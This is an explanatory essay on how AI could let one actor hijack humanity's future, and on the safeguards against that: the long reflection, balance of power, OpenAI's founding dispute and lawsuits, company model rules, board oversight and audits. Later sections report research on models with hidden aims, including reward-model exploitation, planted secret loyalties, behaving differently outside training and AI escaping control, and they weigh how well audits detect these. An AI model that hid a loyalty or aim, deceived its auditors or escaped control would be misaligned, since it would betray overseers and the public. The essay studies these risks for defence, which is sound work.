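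If humanity reached safety without having locked in its future, it could take its time deciding what to do. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *The Precipice* (2020) that people should first bring the risk of extinction very low, and then work out what they want before doing anything irreversible. He called this the long reflection. Ord thought they should be confident in the general direction before each irreversible step, though they would not have to answer every question first. William MacAskill also promoted the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He emphasized variety, with many cultures and political systems existing side by side so that people could learn from how each turned out.

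Both versions assume that people decide better when they have more time. Some support for this comes from Robert F. Kennedy, who helped negotiate the end of the Cuban missile crisis. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes him as believing that if the Americans had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

During the reflection, AI would keep the peace and help people think. Keeping the peace is harder to arrange safely. Any of nearly two hundred states, or a company or religious movement, might want to take an irreversible step, such as building a superintelligence with fixed goals or launching self-replicating probes to settle other stars. A single success could end the reflection for everybody, so someone would have to watch all these groups and be able to stop any of them for as long as the reflection lasted.

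That guard would have most of the power a hijacker wants. If the risk of its deciding to stay were 3% a year, it would almost certainly do so at some point during a century of reflection. Even a sincere guard might never leave, because it could always find some question that people had not thought about enough. In his book, MacAskill called a related difficulty the lock-in paradox: people may need to lock in some institutions to keep values from being locked in.

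Somebody could gain control of the debate even if the guard behaved well. People would probably rely on AI advisers to explain the arguments. If opinion were split 51 to 49, an adviser that everyone used could reverse the result by persuading one in forty people in the majority to switch sides. It could do this by putting one side's best argument first, without censoring anything or lying. Using several advisers from rival makers would help, as long as the makers had different interests.

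Other people would object to the pause itself, including believers who are already sure of the answer and dying patients who want new medicine soon. A reader of Forethought's newsletter doubted there would be enough public will to slow down at all.

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader aim, which he calls viatopia. In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), he defines this as a halfway stage at which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares it to a good education, which keeps a teenager's options open before she knows what she wants to do.

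MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians pick an ideal society and aim for it, and their descendants usually find the ideal appalling. Other people solve the most urgent problem and then the next one, as Karl Popper recommended. MacAskill thinks this second approach fails when many huge problems arrive together, because it gives no way to decide, for example, whether to speed AI up for medicine or slow it down for safety. He suggests aiming for things that would be useful whatever people later want, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He would add conditions that help people choose well, including open options and debates in which better arguments tend to win.

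Viatopia avoids one weakness of the long reflection, because it doesn't require the whole world to stop and think. But the definition doesn't specify who is in charge. A benevolent hijacker who kept the world rich, peaceful and full of debate could claim to be running a viatopia, and she might be right that it was heading towards a good future. Some of MacAskill's conditions count against her, since he wants decision-making that helps people to realise what they value. But he also wants these arrangements to be hard to overturn, which would help her keep control. To rule her out, the definition would need to add that no single actor can close off the remaining options.

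### Several centres of power

Under a balance of power, many projects and states would have strong AI from the start, and none could overrule the rest. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. Each system would serve its own users. Trade, argument, elections and treaties would shape the future, much as they do today.

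A hijacking could still occur if one project pulled ahead. A lead of a few months is worth more when progress is faster, so the balance would be least stable during a rapid acceleration. The strongest members could also work together. In the late eighteenth century, Austria, Prussia and Russia kept the balance among themselves by dividing Poland, which did not regain independence for 123 years. Three AI companies could similarly keep one another in check and still decide the future without consulting anyone else.

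Having more projects also means more chances for a disaster, even without the pressure to cut corners in a race. If each project had a 2% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous system, a single project would have about a 10% chance of doing so within five years. With ten projects, the chance that at least one would do so is about 64%.

Those figures matter most if a single escape is enough to ruin everybody. If the other nine projects could contain the escaped system with AI nearly as strong, ten projects might be safer than one. It is unclear whether defence could keep up with attack, and the answer may depend on the kind of attack. Defenders can repair a software flaw everywhere once they know about it, but a new disease may spread before anyone has made a vaccine. War is also a danger, because a state that expects a rival to reach superintelligence first has a reason to bomb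 the rival's data centres while it still can.

Even a peaceful balance of power could lead humanity to a future nobody chose. Suppose five states all prefer to keep people in command of their weapons, but machines react in seconds and people take minutes. Each state hands command to machines because it fears the others will. People have then lost control of their armies, though no AI project took it from them. MacAskill warns in *Viatopia* that a world without an aim will get whatever markets and rivalry between states produce, and he sees little reason to expect that to be good. A competitive world does at least contain many people who can argue for a change of course, although each may be unable to bring it about alone.

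### Who could stop each of them

| Proposal | Who can stop the process | Which steps are irreversible | Who gains if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient AI | The operators, and outsiders only while the operators still need them | Any order that removes the last people able to resist | Whoever commands the system |
| Limited AI and a pivotal act | Staff and governments beforehand, but perhaps only the project afterwards | The act itself, if rivals can never recover from it | The project's leaders, or nobody if the AI escapes their control |
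| Long reflection | The power that enforces the pause | Few by design, unless the enforcer entrenches itself | The enforcer, and whoever shapes the debate |
| Several centres of power | Each can obstruct the others, but nobody can halt them all | A catastrophic war, or the release of an AI that nobody can contain | The first to break away, or a cartel of the strongest |

Outsiders tend to lose the ability to stop a project at about the time it succeeds, whether it aims for an obedient AI, a pivotal act or an enforced pause. A balance of power preserves that ability, so it protects best against hijacking, but it protects least against an AI escaping control, because a mistake by any one of the projects might let that happen. Which proposal people prefer therefore depends largely on which danger they think is more likely. Yudkowsky expects almost any hurried attempt at superintelligence to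 kill everyone, so he sees a temporary ruler as the smaller risk. Someone who thinks engineers will probably keep AI under control has much less reason to accept such a ruler.

The proposals can also be combined. In a version of Critch's shared process, several states would each hold part of the means to halt dangerous AI work, and none could use those means alone to rule the others. They would still have to decide what to do about a country that refused to join, and people without a state to represent them would have little say. The states would also have to set up this arrangement before any project got far ahead.

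## What existing AI projects have promised and built

Less than two years after starting OpenAI, its founders were arguing over who might end up controlling AGI. In the summer of 2017 it was a non-profit laboratory with 55 staff, and its leaders had realised that they would need billions of dollars for computers. They agreed to set up a for-profit company, then fell out over who should run it. OpenAI (2024) published many of their emails while Elon Musk, one of the founders, was suing it.

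### One founder's terms

Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own at least half of the new company. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but expected this to change quickly. The first round of investors would appoint four directors, and Musk would hold a large majority in that round. His co-founders Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman would have three seats between them. The board would then grow to about twelve members, or to sixteen if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world". With sixteen members, Musk would have a quarter of the votes.

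His rule for adding directors could have prevented this. All but one of the existing directors would have had to approve each new member, so any two could have blocked a newcomer. If Musk's four appointees voted together, they could have kept the board at seven and preserved their majority, leaving Musk in control for as long as he liked. The same rule would have protected them from removal. Nothing in the emails suggests that Musk planned this. He thought that sensible boards hardly ever fight over a single vote, and that if everyone else on the board opposed his side, "we should probably lose".

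On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said that he did not want such control, but they had seen in the negotiation how much control mattered to him, and they feared that he would keep it once the company was close to success. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and they thought it a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator if he chose to when they could build a structure that ruled this out. Their argument fits the domination account of hijacking, because they objected to his having the power at all and did not claim that he would rule badly.

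Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that once a company is on course to build AGI, it matters much more than any individual who might leave. They also asked Altman why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, and how AGI connected to his political goals. They admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had led them to ignore the question of control. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over. He left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and started a rival company, xAI, in 2023.

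OpenAI selected the emails it published in order to embarrass an opponent. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) also alleged that the other founders had "refused to bow to Musk's demands for control". But the central email is not in doubt, because ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes it from the court case.

The same collection shows that the people who objected to Musk's control wanted a commanding lead for OpenAI. In July 2017 Sutskever urged his colleagues to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to a new kind of chip. With enough money, he wrote, they had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Brockman's plan that month was for a non-profit, then a company, then a government project at a date he marked with question marks. The founders had recognized the danger of one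 man controlling OpenAI, but they had done much less to prevent a single project from controlling everything else.

### What the courts have decided

Musk argued in court that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by becoming a business, and that Microsoft, its largest partner, had helped. A ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed that purpose might have settled whether a laboratory's promise to serve humanity has any legal force. A nine-person jury in Oakland, California, rejected his claims on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the jurors found that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing.

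The jurors did not consider whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The first question on the verdict form was whether the claims were too late, and jurors who answered yes were to skip the rest, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding two days later. Musk asked her for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal at once. By mid-August, she had not granted it and he had not yet filed an appeal.

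The rest of the case concerns competition. Musk and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of discouraging investors from funding rivals, and of giving each other exclusive rights to technology and computing power. Gonzalez Rogers doubted these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments before deciding. MLex (2026) reported that she appointed R. David Proctor, a federal judge from Alabama, as mediator on 1 July. OpenAI has countersued Musk for unfair competition, which he denies.

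Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in Texas over ChatGPT's place in Apple's software. They say the arrangement shut out rival chatbots such as Musk's Grok, and OpenAI replies that it isn't exclusive. Apple settled in September 2026 on secret terms. According to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), a jury will hear the case against OpenAI from 15 March 2027, unless the judge first rules for OpenAI without a trial. Both remaining disputes are about competition for customers, investors and computing power, so neither is likely to establish who may enforce a promise made to humanity.

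### Promises by the company

OpenAI made that promise most fully in its 2018 Charter, which commits it to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" and to use any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all. The word "unduly" leaves OpenAI to judge how much concentration is too much. A project that hijacked the future with benevolent aims could also keep the promise to benefit everyone.

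Another clause of OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it, if that project shares OpenAI's values and cares about safety. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This would reduce the pressure to cut corners in a race. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival qualified, and combining two projects' talent and computers would make a single dominant project more likely.

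The Charter has no clause on who may amend or enforce it. OpenAI describes its "primary fiduciary duty" as one to humanity. A person who is owed a fiduciary duty can ordinarily sue if it is breached, but humanity has no representative to sue for it. In American law a state's attorney general usually enforces a charity's purposes, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained conditions before OpenAI restructured in 2025. These two elected officials therefore had some power over the company, but voters in other states and countries had not chosen them.

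In April 2026 Altman published a new list of principles that does not mention the Charter. He promised that OpenAI would resist letting the technology consolidate power "in the hands of the few". He wants democratic processes, not laboratories alone, to make the key decisions about AI, but he did not name any process or say which decisions OpenAI would give up. He promised to be open about when and why the principles change. He also foresaw periods when OpenAI might have to give users less power to make society safer. That may be sensible, but outsiders would most need access to the best models during a dangerous period, so that they could keep watch on whoever else had them.

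The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that Altman contrasts a few powerful companies with ordinary people who have access to AGI, without mentioning a market with many competing providers. OpenAI could then remain the central supplier and still describe itself as spreading power. Altman has elsewhere praised competition between AI projects, so he may not have meant to exclude it. Even so, a company that rents AI to its customers can withdraw the abilities it gives them, much as the benevolent hijacker can withdraw her subjects' freedoms.

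### Rules for the models

Companies also write rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) begins with "red-line principles", which make human safety and human rights paramount. The main body gives the models direct instructions on matters such as truthfulness and style. Its chain of command determines which instructions a model should follow when they conflict. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* ranks OpenAI first, then the developers who build products with its models, then users.

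OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules from defaults. Users and developers can change defaults, such as tone, but cannot override hard rules. Most hard rules forbid models to contribute to catastrophes or physical harm, break the law, or undermine the chain of command. A coup is nearly always illegal, so a model that follows these rules should refuse to help a customer carry one out.

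The rules give much less protection against OpenAI itself, which writes them and sits at the top of the chain of command. One promise does restrict the company. OpenAI says that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages, the standing instructions that users don't normally see, to make a model less objective on purpose. A chief executive who secretly used a system message to make ChatGPT favour his party would break that promise. But the promise doesn't cover training, which is how someone would give a model a secret loyalty.

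OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own judgement. Its reason resembles Yudkowsky's. If OpenAI trained models to obey only orders it thought good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. The Model Spec therefore tells models to help a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company, without first demanding an ethical justification. This avoids imposing OpenAI's morality on users, but it also leaves models with little basis for refusing a lawful order that would concentrate power.

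Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 lists a few things Claude must never do. One is to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to hinder such attempts, as soldiers' refusals have in the past. Claude is to judge legitimacy by whether someone is gaining power by fair means, whether courts, elections or a free press could still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly.

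Asking these questions would identify most of the coups that Forethought describes. For example, Claude should help a minister draft emergency rules that parliament will debate, but refuse if the minister wants to postpone an election indefinitely and hide the plan from the courts. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as a government that lawfully wins a large majority and then weakens each check in turn, as some elected governments have done, without taking any single step that looks like a seizure of power.

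Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist correction by the company, so an executive who controlled the training could remove the prohibition. And the constitution covers only Anthropic's mainstream models, while the company trains others for specialised uses. A hijacker would probably prefer a model built for an army or an internal research team to the one the public uses.

Each company can change its own text. Any OpenAI employee may propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. Dozens of staff have written parts of it, and OpenAI has altered it in response to public comments. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a national constitution, which needs later rulings to settle unforeseen cases. But OpenAI has no equivalent of the judges who decide whether a government has obeyed its constitution, and whom that government cannot easily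 dismiss. The company itself drafts the rules, interprets them, and decides whether it has kept them.

Publishing the rules is still useful because, as OpenAI points out, anyone who wants to change them then has to do so explicitly. Outsiders can compare versions and ask why a prohibition was removed. This check works only if the models follow the published rules, which outsiders cannot establish by reading them.

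### Whether the models keep to the rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. It aims to write rules for behaviour it expects to achieve within about three months, so training often lags behind the rules. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it can't cover every situation. The most worrying possibility is that a model gives the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then acts differently elsewhere.

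In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of tests that covers as many of the Model Spec's requirements as possible, with a few typical scenarios for each. It reports that newer models generally comply better. A small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. The tests are useful for finding ordinary failures, such as flattery or a misread instruction, but much less useful for finding out how a model would respond to a rare order that a powerful person has planned carefully.

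A simple rule from statistics shows how hard such cases are to test. If a model refuses in every one of n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that it fails less often than about

3/n.

An AI that refuses in all 1,000 test trials could still have a true failure rate of 0.3%. At that failure rate, a person who could make 1,000 separate attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting help at least once. Refusal in tests is therefore better protection against an outsider, whose repeated attempts the company might notice, than against an executive who controls the monitoring.

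A secret loyalty is harder to find than a weak refusal, because the testers don't know which order would reveal it. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by giving a language model a concealed aim. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, and it can have odd preferences. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such preferences, such as one for chocolate in recipes, and taught the language model about all of them. They then trained it to exploit most of them. It also exploited the rest, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a set of habits.

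Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three of them could inspect the model itself and its training data, and all three found the aim. They searched the training data, questioned the model in unusual ways, and looked for meaningful patterns in its internal activity. The fourth team could only send messages to the model and read its replies, and it did not find the aim.

The result is encouraging, but four teams is a small sample. Three successes in four are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Even if access made no difference, there would be a one-in-four chance that the only team to fail was the one with the least access. The teams also knew that there was something to find. An auditor examining a real product would have to decide when to stop looking, and would sometimes suspect a model in which there was nothing to find.

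*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, was a larger test, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. One kind was a secret loyalty to a particular country, which is close to what Forethought fears. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Some tools that worked well on their own helped the agent much less than expected, because it sometimes used them poorly or misinterpreted the results. The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour into the model. A method that finds one planted loyalty may therefore miss another, and nobody knows how closely these examples resemble a loyalty that a skilled insider would plant.

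A clean audit is more reassuring the more likely the auditors were to catch a real problem. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a secret loyalty. If auditors with full access would find it 75% of the time, a clean report lowers that chance to about 1.3%. If auditors who can only talk to the model would find it 25% of the time, a clean report lowers it only to about 3.8%. These figures are invented, but they show why access matters. It matters more than the number of audits because ten auditors who all lack the training data may all miss the same problem.

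### Boards, trusts and shared access

Rules and audits need somebody who can act when a leader ignores them. On paper, OpenAI's board has had more power than all but a few company boards. In 2015 Altman proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI's later structure capped investors' profits and, according to a 2022 message to Musk, let the board cancel all equity if safety required it.

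The board used its power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The directors could not enforce their decision, whether or not they had good reasons for it. Sutskever and Brockman had argued in 2017 that staff departures would be a weak check on whoever controlled the company. In 2023 the threat of departures was powerful, but it helped the chief executive against the board.

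Since the restructuring of 2025, a non-profit foundation has appointed the directors of OpenAI's business. The foundation and the business began with largely the same directors, who would often be overseeing themselves. Anthropic gives outsiders a real say over its leaders through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the trustees can judge only what they can find out.

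Forethought proposes combining several measures, so that a leader attempting a coup would have to defeat all of them. Companies would adopt rules against helping with coups and include similar terms in their government contracts. Outside experts would audit models for secret loyalties. Several independent parties would have access to the strongest systems, so that no small group could be far more capable than everyone watching it. For example, a legislature, a court and a rival company might each run the same model as the defence ministry and use it to check the ministry's plans and software.

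Shared access is the hardest of these measures to reverse, since nobody can easily take back abilities that others already have, and this also makes it risky. A model that could find the flaws in an army's computers would be dangerous if many people could use it, and Anthropic held back Claude Mythos for a similar reason. Giving access to a few institutions with different interests avoids most of this danger, but somebody has to choose the institutions.

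### The promises of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could have the kind of access Marks's successful teams had. They might also notice things that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as a small group using a system its colleagues don't know about.

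An evaluator who reports only to the chief executive offers little protection if the chief executive is the one attempting the hijacking. To guard against that, evaluators would need the right to publish their findings or alert a regulator, and a contract that the company could not end because it disliked those findings. So far there are only pledges from two company heads, and each could withdraw his own.

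Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate on the pace of progress, and this has led to a lawsuit. In October, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported on a proposed class action by AI users against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the new name of Musk's xAI. The users say the companies broke antitrust law by collaborating to slow AI down. They asked the judge to refuse SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration.

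The case shows how antitrust law can conflict with efforts to stop a dangerous race. The law prevents rivals from dividing a market among themselves, which helps guard against a cartel of AI companies, one way a few people could decide the future. But rivals may be unable to stop a race without an agreement. A company can admit evaluators without any agreement with its competitors, so that pledge should be less exposed to an antitrust claim. A government could also set the pace by law, which would give the companies a legal basis for slowing down together and give voters some control over the terms.

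On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. These are familiar ways of catching misconduct in finance. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. The president would risk even less, because he chooses the overseer.

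### What one decision could undo

Under Yudkowsky's criteria, builders should take no larger say than anyone else, keep humanity in charge, and leave a way to recover from their mistakes. None of these measures gives people outside the companies a vote, but they can make it harder for a leader to take away everyone else's say. Their value depends on whether they would still hold if the leader, or a government that had taken over the project, wanted to remove them.

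| Measure | Does it bind the project's leaders? | Does it bind a government that takes over? | Who could undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Weakly, since it has no stated enforcer | No | OpenAI |
| Model Spec | Barely, since OpenAI heads the chain of command | No, once the government controls training | The OpenAI staff who approve changes |
| Claude's constitution | Yes, until they retrain the model | Yes, until it retrains the model | Anthropic |
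| Independent board or trust | Yes, if staff and investors respect its decisions | No | For Anthropic's trust, a large majority of shareholders |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, if they can publish what they find | Only while it admits them | The head of each company |
| White House accord | Only through their reputations | No | Any signatory, for itself |
| Access shared among several parties | Yes | Partly, if some of the parties are abroad | Nobody acting alone, if others can run the systems themselves |

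These measures are weakest against governments. Brockman expected one to take over eventually, and most of the measures assume a company that answers to the law and a state that enforces it. A dispute in early 2026 showed how much pressure a state can apply without taking over. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by declaring the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label meant to drive away its government business, and Anthropic went to court. The company's rules restrained the government for a time, but only because the government still needed the company's agreement, and it could look for another supplier.

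The measures work best together, but only if they are independent of one another. If the same person appoints the board, hires the auditors and approves the model's rules, there is only one check. Most existing measures depend on a company's own leaders in this way, so adding more like them helps less than moving one or two outside the leaders' control.

### The objection that companies already have too much power

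Many critics think that worrying about a future hijacking distracts from the power companies and states already hold. In a 2023 statement about a proposed pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues argued that AI is already causing harm, and that the harm comes from the decisions of people and corporations. They pointed to exploited workers, data taken without consent, and the concentration of power. On this view, a chief executive who warns about a superintelligent dictator is describing an imaginary threat and avoiding questions about his own company's market share.

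The 2026 accord asks companies to guard against extreme dangers but leaves them to police themselves. Altman's principles present OpenAI's growth, including its enormous purchases of computing power, as a way to spread prosperity. People have argued for years over whether OpenAI would save or betray humanity, but the claims still before the courts concern investors, exclusive contracts and a place on the iPhone. Courts have more than a century of experience with these ordinary forms of corporate power.

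But a future hijacker would probably start from this kind of power. A company becomes dominant by gaining customers, chips, government contracts and influence over the law. By the time its control clearly threatened humanity's long-run future, ordinary remedies might no longer work. Someone worried about 2040 therefore has good reason to support stronger antitrust enforcement, protection for whistleblowers and limits on government surveillance today. These measures are worth having even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

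The two concerns sometimes call for different policies. Breaking up a dominant company would reduce its power now but could add competitors to a dangerous race. Letting the leading companies coordinate might slow the race but would strengthen them against everyone else. Ending today's abuses would not remove the later danger, since a company that paid its workers well and respected privacy could still build a system that obeyed one person. The critics' strongest point is that if the companies decide which dangers take priority, they will tend to choose distant ones that cost them little to address, and an outside evaluator they invite in will have little power to change that.
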